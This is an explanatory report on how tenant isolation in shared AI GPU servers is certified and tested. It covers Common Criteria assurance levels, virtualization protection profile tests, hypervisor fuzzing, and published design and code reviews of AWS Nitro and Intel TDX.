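# Certifying the Isolation of Tenants in Shared AI Computing Infrastructure

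## Shared AI servers and how a security evaluation works

Cloud providers often run AI workloads for several customers, called tenants, on one physical machine. The provider separates tenants with an isolation layer, which is any hardware or software mechanism that stops one tenant from reading, changing or disrupting another's workload. A tenant may be training a model on medical records, or serving one whose parameters were expensive to produce, and usually cannot inspect the provider's machines or read the code that runs on them. One alternative is certification, in which an independent laboratory examines a product against a written claim about its security. An authority that oversees the laboratory issues a certificate if the product passes.

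The best-established framework for security evaluations is the Common Criteria, an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 15408. Government agencies from twelve countries jointly hold the copyright, and laboratories use it to evaluate products as different as integrated circuits, operating systems and office printers. Each certificate covers a particular product in a particular configuration, but an AI server is made up of products from several makers, so it helps to consider a specific machine.

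### One server, two tenants

The example server has eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Tenant A and tenant B each rent half of the server. Each tenant has a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs its own operating system on part of the physical server. Each virtual machine directly controls four GPUs. The tenants share the main processors, the memory, the network connection and a management service that sets up both halves. A hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among virtual machines, controls their access to all these resources.

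NVIDIA's HGX boards fit this description. Their GPUs exchange data over fast links called NVLink, and switch chips called NVSwitches connect every GPU to every other. A program called Fabric Manager configures the switches. According to NVIDIA's guide to the program, its ordinary mode joins all the GPUs into one memory fabric. This suits a single customer training one large model, but when customers A and B share the board, it leaves a path from A's GPUs to B's that somebody has to close.

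Closing it requires the operator to partition the switch fabric and write custom client software to control Fabric Manager. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* lists this arrangement, two virtual machines with four GPUs each, among the cases that need both steps. So some of the code that separates A from B is probably the provider's own, and a certificate for another company's hypervisor would not cover that code.

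The guide describes three ways to run such a board for several tenants. Under full passthrough, the virtual machines receive the switches along with the GPUs, which requires little from the hypervisor but gives four-GPU machines uneven link bandwidth on H100 boards. A vGPU mode depends on NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. NVIDIA recommends a "shared NVSwitch" mode, in which tenants receive only GPUs and a separate trusted virtual machine, the service VM, holds the switches. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AE)*, documentation for a cloud management platform, describes the same design, with one small service VM running permanently on each host and the switches hidden from tenants. The example server uses the shared NVSwitch mode on an H100 board.

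### A job on its way through the layers

At any layer, B might learn A's data, alter A's data or computation, or deprive A of the machine. Security engineers call the properties at stake confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Common Criteria (2022) uses the same three categories. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government body, oversees Common Criteria evaluations in the United States and publishes requirements for product types. Its *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025), since replaced by a 2026 edition, lists threats including data leaking between virtual machines, a compromise that removes the separation between them, and one virtual machine starving the others of memory or processing time.

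Suppose A submits a training job. Before any computation, a scheduler finds a host with a free set of four linked GPUs. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes how specific GPUs, at specific hardware addresses, are then bound to the virtual machine for as long as it exists. On an H100 board, the hypervisor picks a supported partition, determines which GPUs it contains, has Fabric Manager activate it and starts the virtual machine. The second step relies on a table that the provider's software must keep to match GPU numbers to hardware addresses, because Fabric Manager on this generation identifies GPUs by a physical number and leaves the address fields blank. If two entries in that table were swapped, A would receive a GPU that the switches had grouped with B's. Even strong memory protection in the hypervisor would not prevent this kind of mistake.

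A's training data then arrive over the network. The network card and its drivers handle packets for both tenants and must deliver A's packets only to A, unaltered, without letting a flood of B's traffic crowd them out. The Nitro System that underlies AWS's cloud moves this work onto separate hardware cards. A security chip protects the firmware and the boot process, and a minimized hypervisor isolates resources (AWS, 2024). If the job spans several servers, the network between them must also keep tenants apart. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, warns that turning off certain routing shortcuts only stops one GPU from relaying another's traffic to a different server. GPUs can still reach each other in other ways, so separating tenants requires further mechanisms.

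Inside the virtual machine, A's operating system loads the data into memory and prepares it on the main processor. The hypervisor must prevent B from reading or writing A's memory, erase whatever A leaves in memory before B gets that memory, and ration processor time. The two virtual machines may still use the same processor caches, and B may be able to infer something about A's work from how long B's own memory accesses take. Unintended leaks like this, through timing, cache use or power consumption, are called side channels, and they can remain even when the hypervisor enforces every access rule correctly.

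The prepared data go to A's four GPUs. A GPU can read and write main memory without going through the processor, so the server needs another piece of hardware, the IOMMU, to limit which memory each device can access. The hypervisor also configures the IOMMU, and an error in that configuration could let A's GPUs access B's memory even where A's ordinary programs could not.

While the job runs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results through the NVSwitches, which the service VM has programmed to block traffic to GPUs outside the partition. On the older A100 boards, a tenant's virtual machine did not need to communicate with the service VM during a job. On H100 and later boards, according to NVIDIA, the tenant's GPUs send specialized packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager, in part because a newer feature requires changes to the switch settings as the workload runs. Fabric Manager, a trusted component,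 therefore receives input from an untrusted tenant, and a careful evaluator would examine that interface.

Both tenants also depend on the service VM for availability. If it crashes, virtual machines that are already running continue, but the provider cannot reliably start or retire partitions until it is running again. Restarting it also affects the partitions already in use.

When the job ends, the hypervisor shuts down A's virtual machine, has Fabric Manager deactivate the partition, and resets the GPUs unless the shutdown already reset them. Without a reset, whatever A left in GPU memory might still be there for the next tenant.

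NVIDIA's nvswitch-audit tool reads the switches' routing tables and prints the number of links between each pair of GPUs. The company recommends running it whenever a partition starts or stops. On the example server, the printout should show links within each group of four and none between the groups. Newer B200 boards do not support the tool.

### Containers and divided GPUs

Many providers separate customers with containers instead of virtual machines, or use both. A container packages an application with the files it needs, but all containers on a machine normally share one operating system kernel. The kernel keeps them apart with namespaces, which limit what a process can see, and cgroups, which limit how much of the machine it can use. Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers, adds rules about who may issue which commands. Juniper recommends this combination to separate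 the workloads of different teams and users on shared GPU infrastructure.

The difference matters most when the software has a flaw. If A and B run in containers on one kernel, a serious bug in that kernel may expose both. If each has a virtual machine, an attacker who takes over A's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. A provider can also run containers inside each tenant's virtual machine, which remains the boundary between tenants. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2026) does not address containers, so a certificate under that profile is no evidence about a service that separates tenants with containers alone.

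Providers face a similar choice with GPUs. The example server uses direct assignment, also known as passthrough, which gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. This reduces flexibility because NVIDIA does not support live migration (moving a running workload to another host) with passthrough GPUs. It also wastes capacity when a tenant needs only a fraction of a GPU.

Partitioning lets several tenants use one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, or MIG, splits a chip into instances that run at the same time, each with its own memory, cache and computing units. A GPU in this mode cannot exchange data directly with other GPUs over NVLink, so it is a poor fit for a job that needs four GPUs working together. In time-slicing, the other common method, tenants take turns on the same computing units. On boards with NVSwitches, NVIDIA supports only time-sliced virtual GPUs, not MIG-based ones.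 In Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning*, the feature that activates switch partitions works with full GPUs and passthrough GPUs but not with MIG slices.

These options put the boundary between tenants A and B in different places. With whole GPUs, isolation depends on the switches, the IOMMU and the reset between tenants. With MIG, A and B share a single chip, and NVIDIA's hardware design separates them. With time-slicing, they take turns using the same circuits. Test results for one arrangement are therefore weak evidence about the others, and "GPU isolation" in a provider's brochure could mean any of them.

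### From security target to certificate

The Common Criteria starts with someone who owns something worth protecting but lacks the expertise to judge the protection, or does not want to rely on the developer's word. An evaluation checks whether the protective measures are sufficient, meaning that they would counter the threats if they worked as described, and correct, meaning that they do work as described.

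An evaluation begins with the developer defining the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration to be examined. Common Criteria allows the target to be a whole product, part of one or a combination of several, provided nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Everything outside the target counts as the operational environment. For the example server, a hypervisor vendor might include the hypervisor and its management software but leave out the GPUs, switches and processor. NIAP's virtualization profile similarly excludes the platform, meaning the hardware, firmware and host operating system on which the product runs.

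The developer then writes the security target, the document that sets out the claims made about the product and what the evaluators must check. It lists the assets, the threats to them and the assumptions, and it divides the protective work into objectives for the product and objectives for its environment. The evaluators determine whether the product meets its objectives, but the evaluation does not establish that anyone meets the objectives for the environment. For instance, the developer could assign the resetting of GPUs to the provider in the hypervisor's security target, and the laboratory would then have no duty to test whether the provider resets them.

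Developers often write a security target that claims conformance to a protection profile, which is a published set of security requirements for a class of products. If the profile requires exact conformance, the security target may draw its requirements only from that profile. This makes products easier to compare, but a vendor with an unusual protection for GPU memory cannot unilaterally add it to the evaluated claim.

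A laboratory then evaluates the product. It must hold a license or equivalent approval from the scheme it works under. In the United States, the national laboratory accreditation program accredits the laboratory and NIAP approves it. The evaluators follow a companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology. They check that the security target is coherent, then study design documents and user guidance, run tests, and look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. They record a verdict of pass or fail, and the reasons for it, in an evaluation technical report.

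The report goes to the certification body, which Common Criteria calls an evaluation authority. This body sets standards for the laboratories in its scheme, monitors the quality of their work, and issues the certificate. Certification bodies check evaluations of requirements documents as well as of products. For version 1.0 of the virtualization profile, for example, NIAP's own validation team reported on the evaluation of the profile.

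A single laboratory may work under several authorities. The German company atsec lists schemes in Germany, the United States, Sweden, Italy, Singapore and Qatar in its *Common Criteria Evaluation*, and says more than thirty countries recognize the resulting certificates. It also works under EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria-based certification scheme, whose certificates are valid in every member state. SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, adapts the Common Criteria approach to the chips and software platforms inside connected devices.

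Buyers will see certificates from two editions of the standard for some time. The current edition, CC:2022, replaced version 3.1, and the authorities have since published corrections and interpretations for it in Common Criteria (2025). According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), most new evaluations under version 3.1 could start only until June 2024, but those that claim exact conformance to a profile may start until the end of 2026. New evaluations under CC:2022 may use the older profiles until the end of 2027.

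### What a product does and how hard anyone checked

Common Criteria documents distinguish functional requirements from assurance requirements, and much confusion about certificates comes from mixing them up. A functional requirement describes what the product must do. On the example server, one might be that the hypervisor prevents tenant B's virtual machine from reading tenant A's memory. An assurance requirement describes the work that gives grounds for believing that the product does this. For example, the developer may have to supply a design at a certain level of detail, and the evaluators may have to repeat a sample of the developer's tests.

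Evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, are predefined packages containing only assurance requirements. Common Criteria (2022) defines all seven in its fifth part. The table lists the main design evidence, testing and analysis at each level. The last column gives the AVA_VAN grade, a five-step measure of how thoroughly evaluators search for exploitable flaws.

| Level and official name | Design evidence | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
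|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces; user guidance | Evaluators test the product against its specification | Search of public sources for potential flaws, with penetration tests (1) |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Adds a basic design and a description of the security architecture | Developer supplies test results; evaluators confirm a sample and run their own tests | Analysis of the design documents; resists an attacker of basic potential (2) |
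| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Adds an architectural design and a fuller interface description | Adds an analysis of test coverage, and testing against the basic design | As EAL2 (2) |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Adds a complete interface specification, a modular design and the source code or hardware drawings of the security functions | As EAL3 | Analysis also draws on the implementation; enhanced-basic attacker (3) |
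| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Adds semi-formal design descriptions and well-structured internals | Adds testing against the modular design | Methodical analysis; moderate attacker (4) |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of selected security policies, a complete mapping of the implementation and minimally complex internals | Adds rigorous coverage analysis and ordered functional tests | Advanced methodical analysis; high-potential attacker (5) |
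| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal interface specification and a formal high-level design | Adds testing against the implementation; evaluators confirm all the developer's test results | As EAL6 (5) |

"Semi-formal" here means a restricted notation with defined meanings, and "formal" means mathematical. Higher levels also set stricter rules for how the developer works. From EAL3 upward, for example, evaluators consider the security of the development environment, to make it harder to tamper with the product before delivery.

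The steps between levels are uneven. Moving from EAL3 to EAL4 adds design detail, access to the implementation and a somewhat stronger assumed attacker, but no new kind of functional testing. EAL2 and EAL3 assume the same attacker, as do EAL6 and EAL7. The levels also differ in how practical they are. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. Common Criteria considers EAL4 the highest level likely to be economical to retrofit to an existing product line, which partly explains why a large commercial hypervisor would stop there. EAL7 is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions that lend themselves to extensive formal analysis. A whole AI server, with its drivers, switch software and management service, falls far short of that description.

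A plus sign after a level means that the developer added a requirement or replaced one with a stronger version. For example, in April 2026 atsec completed an EAL4+ evaluation of L4Re, a separation kernel, which is a small operating system core that divides a machine into partitions and controls the flow of information between them. The plus sign does not identify the change, so a reader has to look it up. The standard does not recognize a level with a requirement missing. Many certificates have no level. In atsec's list of completed work, the NIAP entries show only conformance to a protection profile, which sets its own assurance requirements. Such a certificate cannot be ranked against an EAL4 certificate by label alone.

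The number also does not show what the product claimed to protect. A higher level means more scrutiny of that claim, which may be narrow. Suppose the hypervisor on the example server holds an EAL5 certificate whose security target covers the separation of main memory between virtual machines but treats the GPUs and switches as part of the environment. The evaluators have read the design closely and tried hard to break the memory separation. If B then reaches A's GPUs through a badly configured switch, the certificate is still accurate because it did not cover the switch. An EAL2 evaluation that included the switch configuration would have involved less scrutiny, but it would have examined something relevant to this attack. The introduction to Common Criteria tells purchasers that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties and methods that the evaluators used.

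The standard provides a way to combine separately evaluated parts, such as the hypervisor, the GPU firmware and the management software, which might help close the gap. Evaluators use "composed assurance packages" to examine how the components rely on each other. These packages apply only to components that have been through their own evaluation or are going through one. On the example server, Fabric Manager and the provider's custom software for controlling it would also have to meet this condition if the composed product included them.

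## What laboratory tests of a hypervisor show

In functional testing, the laboratory installs the hypervisor and checks whether it behaves as its security target claims. For each requirement, the evaluators carry out a test, compare the result with the expected one, and record a pass or a fail. The testing counts as independent because the laboratory's own staff run it, even when they repeat tests that the developer wrote.

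A protection profile can prescribe the evaluators' activities for products that claim conformance to it. NIAP's 2026 virtualization profile divides each activity into three parts: what evaluators must find in the security target's description of the product, what they must find in the administrator's guidance, and which tests they must run. For several of the requirements that matter most to tenants, the profile specifies no tests.

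### Three activities from the virtualization profile

The profile's requirement for separating virtual machines has four elements. The developer must list every channel through which virtual machines can exchange data, such as a virtual network or a copy-and-paste function. Sharing must be off by default. Administrators must be able to switch each channel on and off. Data may pass between virtual machines only through the listed channels.

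The evaluators run a ten-step test on each documented channel. They create two virtual machines with default settings and confirm that the machines cannot communicate over the channel. They create two more with the channel enabled and confirm that data gets through. Next they create a pair with the channel enabled on only one machine and confirm that no data gets through. They then enable the channel on the other machine, confirm that data gets through, disable it again and confirm that the data stops.

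The successful transfers matter as much as the blocked ones, because a broken channel would also block everything. But the profile gives pass criteria only for the default setting and the administrators' controls. The evaluators check that nothing passes outside the listed channels by reading the developer's explanation of how the product prevents it. An attacker in tenant B's virtual machine would look for undocumented channels, but it is hard to see how a fixed procedure could require evaluators to test them.

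The hypervisor must also clear physical memory before giving it to a virtual machine. The profile prescribes no test for this. Instead, the evaluators check that the security target explains when and how the hypervisor clears memory, and under what conditions it hands memory over without clearing it. If the explanation is complete but the code skips some pages, this check will not reveal the error.

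The profile requires a hands-on test for reused disk space. An evaluator fills more than half of a physical disk with non-zero data, releases the space without erasing it, and creates a virtual disk at least as large as the released space on the same device. The two areas must overlap; on a 10-terabyte disk, a 6-terabyte file and a 6-terabyte virtual disk share at least 2 terabytes. The evaluator then scans the virtual disk from outside the virtual machine and checks that it contains only zeros, apart from the file system's own records. A laboratory could probably design a similar test for main memory, but the profile does not require one.

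The third activity tests hypercalls, the requests that software in a virtual machine makes to the hypervisor. The hypervisor must check the parameters of each request before acting on it. For every documented hypercall, the evaluators send one invalid parameter from inside a virtual machine. The product passes if it returns an error, and fails if it crashes, generates an exception or returns no error.

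This is also a real test, but a limited one. Suppose a hypercall takes a memory address and a length. An evaluator can complete the activity by sending an absurd length and getting an error back. A more dangerous input might combine an acceptable length with a very high address, so that their sum overflows and points to someone else's memory. The profile does not require evaluators to try that combination, nor does it expect them to look for the flaw in the source code.

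The table shows how the profile treats five other requirements that bear on isolation.

| Requirement | What the evaluators run |
|---|---|
| The hypervisor checks data that a virtual machine sends to virtual devices | At least one illegal or out-of-range value for each interface that takes parameters |
| Administrators control which virtual machines can use each physical resource | Grant access and confirm that it works; withhold access and confirm that it fails |
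| One virtual machine cannot affect the random numbers supplied to another | Request numbers from several machines at nearly the same time and confirm that they differ |
| Hardware mechanisms constrain virtual machines that have direct access to devices | Nothing; documentation check only |
| Software in a virtual machine cannot disrupt other virtual machines, the hypervisor or the platform | Nothing; documentation check only |

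On the example server, a developer could list the GPUs among the controllable resources. The evaluators would then confirm that tenant B's virtual machine cannot use a GPU that the administrator withheld from it. They would not have to test whether the IOMMU stops A's GPUs from reading B's memory, because that protection is one of the hardware mechanisms. Penetration testing, a separate part of the evaluation, lets them go beyond the scripted tests.

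### What two laboratories tested

Certification reports show what evaluators have done. Neither of the two products below was evaluated against a profile, so no profile prescribed their tests. Both hold EAL2+ certificates. In both cases, the plus sign refers to the developer's procedures for handling reported flaws and adds no functional testing.

Nutanix Cloud Platform 6.8 combines a hypervisor with storage, networking and management software. Its evaluation began in August 2023, and it received its certificate in February 2026. *Nutanix Cloud Platform v6.8* (2026), a report by Italy's certification body, OCSI, states that the laboratory CCLab tested a cluster of three servers running the AHV hypervisor (build 20230302.100173) and hosting three virtual machines.

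Nutanix had written manual tests for login, audit records, security management, access control and information flow control. The evaluators repeated all of them, although EAL2 requires only a sample, and added five of their own. They checked that operations on virtual machines produced audit records. They listed the virtual machines through a programming interface, invalidated their credentials and tried to disable one of the machines. They also tried operations as a newly created database user, tested types of user that Nutanix's tests had missed, and tested the database service through its programming interface. Every test produced the expected result.

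None of the five additions involved one virtual machine trying to read another's memory. This fits the claims, because the security functions that OCSI lists do not include the separation of main memory. They cover audit, login, management, access to virtual disks, and continued operation after a host or disk fails.

The laboratory also tested on only one server model, while the certification report lists 25 as supported. The argument for covering the others is that they all run the same binaries and the security functions do not change with the hardware. That is reasonable for logins and audit records but would be weaker for memory isolation, which depends heavily on processor features.

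Red Hat Virtualization 4.3, certified in January 2022, is an older case but more relevant to tenant isolation. Its security target took 19 requirements from the 2016 edition of NIAP's virtualization profile. They included separation between virtual machines, clearing of reused memory and hardware-based isolation, but not hypercall controls. OCSI's *Red Hat Virtualization v4.3* (2022) describes how atsec tested release 4.3.17 on servers with Intel Xeon processors. Red Hat supplied an almost fully automated test suite, and the evaluators ran all the automated tests and most of the others.

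They then added nine tests. In one, they connected two virtual machines through a virtual switch and confirmed that the machines could communicate, then put the network into isolation mode and confirmed that no traffic entered or left. In another, they ran a fuzzing program, which generates large numbers of unusual inputs, inside a virtual machine and checked that the host was unaffected. Most of the others were more ordinary, such as removing a virtual CD and checking that the virtual machine could no longer read it.

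The evaluators used fuzzing again in their vulnerability analysis, with one tool that searches systematically for hidden processor instructions and another that runs random streams of instructions. They found no flaws. The certification report does not give the number of inputs, the running time or the share of the hypervisor's code that the tools reached, so readers cannot judge how thorough the testing was.

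### Fuzzing a hypervisor

A fuzzer feeds generated inputs to a program and watches for crashes or other signs of error. It can try far more cases than a person could write. The main difficulty is that a hypervisor rejects most random inputs at its first check, so those inputs never test the code after it.

*NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2025) addresses this problem for nested virtualization, which lets a tenant run its own hypervisor inside a virtual machine. Current processors do not support this natively, so the host hypervisor must emulate the processor's virtualization features in software and check the requests that the tenant's hypervisor makes. On Intel processors, each request to start an inner virtual machine comes with a description of that machine's state. The layout used in the paper has 8,000 bits in 165 fields, and complicated rules determine which values are valid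 together.

Random states almost never satisfy these rules. In a sample of 10,000, the researchers' correction program had to change 493 bits on average to make a random state valid. Fully valid states, however, do not exercise the code that handles errors. NecoFuzz therefore corrects random bits to a valid state, then typically flips one to eight bits in each of one to three fields. Mistakes in checking tend to appear with such nearly valid states. NecoFuzz also varies the order of instructions and the processor features available to the virtual machine. It checks its own version of the rules against a physical processor because the manuals are incomplete.

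NecoFuzz ran for 48 hours against KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to test the code specific to nested virtualization. Over five runs, it executed a median of 84.7% of the 1,681 lines on Intel and 74.2% of the 387 lines on AMD. Syzkaller, an existing fuzzer for operating system kernels, reached 61.4% on Intel and 7.0% on AMD, where it lacks a dedicated test program. NecoFuzz found six previously unknown vulnerabilities: two in KVM, three in Xen and one in VirtualBox. The developers confirmed all six and have fixed four.

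On a shared server with nested virtualization enabled, tenant B could have used one of the Xen flaws to halt tenant A's work. Tenant B's hypervisor could set a field to a value that tells a processor to wait for a start-up signal. Xen copied the value without checking it, and the entire host stopped responding. NIAP's profile forbids this kind of disruption, but that requirement is one of those without a test. A provider could avoid the flaw by leaving nested virtualization switched off.

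KVM's 84 hand-written unit test cases take about 20 minutes and executed 72.0% of the same Intel code, not far behind the fuzzer. But coverage is a limited measure, because a line of code can work for one value and fail for another. One of the KVM flaws occurred only when the host had a particular memory feature disabled and the inner machine was set to 64-bit mode without a setting that this mode needs. The processor silently treats that setting as on. KVM treated it as off, mismanaged its memory tables and wrote outside the bounds of an array.

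Ishii and colleagues also tried to reproduce known vulnerabilities, and NecoFuzz failed to detect three. The fuzzer detects a problem only when a machine crashes, an internal check fails or a monitoring tool reports an illegal operation. A flaw that lets a tenant misuse the host's privileges may cause none of these. This seriously limits the tests as evidence of isolation, because a leak of one tenant's data to another could look like normal operation.

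The method may still suit certification laboratories. Many fuzzers choose their next inputs using feedback about which code they have reached. Turning this feedback on or off changed NecoFuzz's coverage by only about three percentage points, so a laboratory could probably use the method on a hypervisor whose source code it cannot see, as is usual in an EAL2 evaluation. NecoFuzz does not cover virtual devices, side channels or flaws that depend on several processors interacting, so the laboratory would need other tools for those.

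### What a billion clean trials prove

Suppose a laboratory sends n independent random inputs to a hypervisor and sees no failure. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. After a billion trials without a failure, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in a billion inputs of this kind cause one.

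Even for accidental failures, this bound is weaker than it sounds. Software that makes 10,000 requests a second makes a billion in about 28 hours, so the bound would still allow roughly three failures in that time.

The bound is close to worthless against an attacker, who can study the code to find an input that fails. Suppose one hypercall fails only when a parameter has one particular 64-bit value. The probability that a billion random trials would hit that value is 10⁹/2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 100 billion. The laboratory would almost certainly see no failures, and its bound of 3 in a billion would be correct, but an attacker who had found the value in the code would need only one attempt. Trying every value at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

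The calculation describes how often randomly drawn inputs cause failures, but an attacker chooses the input. Fuzzers like NecoFuzz partly make up for this by testing mostly where flaws are likely. If a fuzzer takes an otherwise valid state of 8,000 bits and flips one at random, it hits any given bit about once in 8,000 tries, so it can easily trigger a flaw that depends on one wrong bit. But its inputs are then no longer an even sample of all possible inputs, so the 3/n bound applies only to the mixture that the fuzzer produces. The fuzzer would still have almost no chance of finding a flaw that depends on one arbitrary 64-bit value. Ruling out such a flaw requires an argument that covers every input, such as a mathematical proof.

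The formula does not apply to scripted tests. Evaluators who ran the ten-step separation test a thousand times would mostly be repeating the same trial, and would learn little more than they did from the first run.

### What a passed test is good for

Scripted tests are better at catching missing, broken or misdescribed mechanisms than at finding hidden flaws. Keller, writing for Nutanix in *Nutanix Cloud Platform v6.8 awarded International Common Criteria EAL2+ Certification*, says the certificate indicates that the security functions were tested and performed as the company's documentation and public statements describe. The laboratory's work supports this fairly modest claim for the cases the evaluators tried. Similarly, a buyer of Red Hat's product had good grounds to believe that its network isolation mode existed and blocked ordinary traffic when an administrator turned it on.

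Such tests could catch some serious errors on the example server. An evaluator could probably find swapped entries in the table that matches GPU numbers to hardware addresses just by starting both virtual machines and checking which physical GPUs each received. The evaluator would not need to be a skilled attacker, but the target of evaluation would have to include the provider's own software.

By rerunning old tests after an update, a developer can discover that the update broke a protection that used to work, provided that the tests exercise the broken part. Citrix's *XenServer 7.1 CU2 awarded Common Criteria EAL2 status* (2019) describes how the company automated its evaluation tests, which allowed it to run them well before release. Nutanix's manual tests can serve the same purpose, but somebody has to carry them out each time.

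A certificate covers only one version of a hypervisor, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Citrix Hypervisor 8.2 LTSR Premium Edition (CU1)* (2022) confirms for that product. Showing that isolation still works after an update therefore requires new tests of the updated version, preferably on a machine with the same GPUs, switches and settings.

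## What design review and code review find

Design reviewers check whether a product's architecture would enforce the security claim if developers built it exactly as described, while code reviewers look for mistakes in a particular implementation. Both work by reading the design or the code, whereas a test shows how a hypervisor behaves on the inputs that someone tried.

On the example server, the hypervisor uses the IOMMU to limit which memory each GPU can access. Suppose the design lets a GPU start working before those limits take effect. Even a flawless implementation would then briefly let B's GPUs read A's memory, and a reviewer could discover this from a diagram of the start-up sequence. Now suppose the design is sound, but a programmer has miscalculated the end of B's memory by one page, and that page belongs to A. The diagram would not show this error, so somebody would have to read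 the code or happen to test that page to find it.

The Common Criteria levels determine how much of this reading an evaluator can do. EAL1 covers little more than the interfaces. From EAL2, the developer must also explain how the design stops attackers from tampering with the protections or bypassing them. From EAL4, the evaluators receive source code, but before EAL6 the developer has to show how only a sample of it corresponds to the design. The EAL2+ evaluations of Nutanix's and Red Hat's products therefore involved some design review but did not require anyone to read the code, although Red Hat's hypervisor is open source.

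### NCC Group's review of the AWS Nitro System

AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to assess its claims about its employees' access to Nitro servers. The review took place in the first quarter of 2023, and *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) lists seven claims. AWS claimed that its staff cannot log in to a host, that the administrative interfaces cannot reach customer content, and that staff cannot read content in instance storage, on encrypted disk volumes or in encrypted network traffic. It also claimed that every use of an administrative interface is authenticated, authorized and logged, and that hosts run only tested and signed software delivered through a controlled service.

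The reviewers interviewed several of AWS's senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer. They also used an AWS system to read internal design documents, without taking copies. They found no gaps in the design and concluded that it fully supported all seven claims. For example, administrators work with short-lived access tokens that cover only particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines a dishonest administrator could affect. However, the claim about stored content does not cover unencrypted disk volumes, which customers can still choose.

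The reviewers did not examine the implementation in detail or run any tests. Under their method, a claim would fail only if the design could not meet it, and they do not vouch that what AWS told them was accurate or that the running system matches the design. Some of their conclusions go further than design documents can support. They describe AWS's monitoring as effective based on AWS's internal attack exercises, and they give weight to AWS having no business reason to let employees see customer data. That is plausible for the company, but a dishonest employee may have other incentives.

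The scope also left out the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro cards with their firmware and software, the wider control services of AWS's cloud, and physical security. If tenant A worries about an AWS administrator, the review gives A some reason to believe that AWS did not design a way in. If A worries about tenant B, the review offers almost nothing, because the hypervisor that separates them was out of scope. (AWS has since turned to mathematical proof for a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine.)

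### Three reviews of Intel TDX with the source code

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are a processor feature that protects a virtual machine from the provider as well as from other tenants. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and Intel software called the TDX module stands between the virtual machine and the provider's hypervisor. The module does part of a hypervisor's job, so its flaws are a fair guide to what reviewers find in hypervisors.

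Intel gave outside teams the source code of its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) for three reviews. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) examined version 1.0 for Google before Intel released it. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) covered version 1.5. Google reviewed version 1.5 in 2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) published the results after Intel had fixed the vulnerabilities.

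| Review | Team and time | Methods beyond reading code and design documents | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aktas and colleagues | Five Google engineers; nine months in 2022 | Tools for searching and analyzing code; no test machines | 10, from 81 possible lines of attack |
| Hania and colleagues | Three authors from Microsoft and two from Intel; four months, ending in a two-week session on site | An emulator, written for the review, that runs the module without TDX hardware | 6, from 29 possible lines of attack |
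| Swidowski and colleagues | Five Google engineers; second and third quarters of 2025 | A machine with TDX, a purpose-built test toolkit, code analysis tools and a language model | 5 |

The most serious flaw in version 1.0 was in a program that helps to start TDX. When this program handed control back to untrusted software, it restored that software's interrupt settings slightly too early. An interrupt that arrived before the handover was complete could run untrusted code with the program's privileges, which would compromise every protected virtual machine on the server. Intel rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Reviewers could not have found it from a design document that said only "return control to the host". Before releasing the processors, Intel fixed nine of the ten flaws by changing the code and addressed the other by changing its instructions to firmware developers.

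Reading the code also exposed weaknesses in the design. Aktas and colleagues noticed that this program belongs to a family of Intel modules that all run with the same privileges. A flaw in an unrelated module from that family could therefore break TDX, even if Intel wrote the TDX code carefully.

The Microsoft and Intel team found a clearer design flaw in live migration. A helper program handles the encryption keys when a virtual machine moves to another server. A tenant decides whether to trust the helper by checking an attestation report, a signed statement of what the machine has started. But during a migration, the helper itself protected the data behind that report. A malicious host could supply its own helper and forge the data, and a tenant's server might then send secrets to an impostor. Code that followed the design would have had the same flaw. Intel changed the design so that the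 report keeps the identity of the helper on the receiving server.

The worst flaw found in Google's 2025 review also came from migration. The module loads a migrated virtual machine's settings in stages and can pause between them. During a pause, it still accepted a command for creating new virtual machines, which could change settings it had already checked. A malicious host could use this command to mark a protected machine as open for debugging, which gave the host full access to the machine's memory. Each command's checks were reasonable on their own. Intel fixed the flaw by adding an internal state that blocks the creation command once an import has begun.

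A later change to the code may have introduced this flaw, so the Microsoft team did not necessarily miss it. New features gave reviewers more to find. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module, about 8,000 of them definitions and tables. Google had never switched on live migration for its own customers, so they were not exposed to the worst flaw. The other four flaws could leak the module's own memory. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, the Google team also reported 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions.

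The TDX reports describe more than twenty confirmed flaws and NCC Group found none, but these counts do not show that Nitro is safer. NCC Group asked a narrower question and worked from material that would not have revealed most of the TDX flaws. None of the three TDX teams could read the source code of MCHECK, a program that checks the server's configuration before TDX starts, because Intel delivers it encrypted. For that part, they relied on Intel's account much as NCC Group relied on AWS's.

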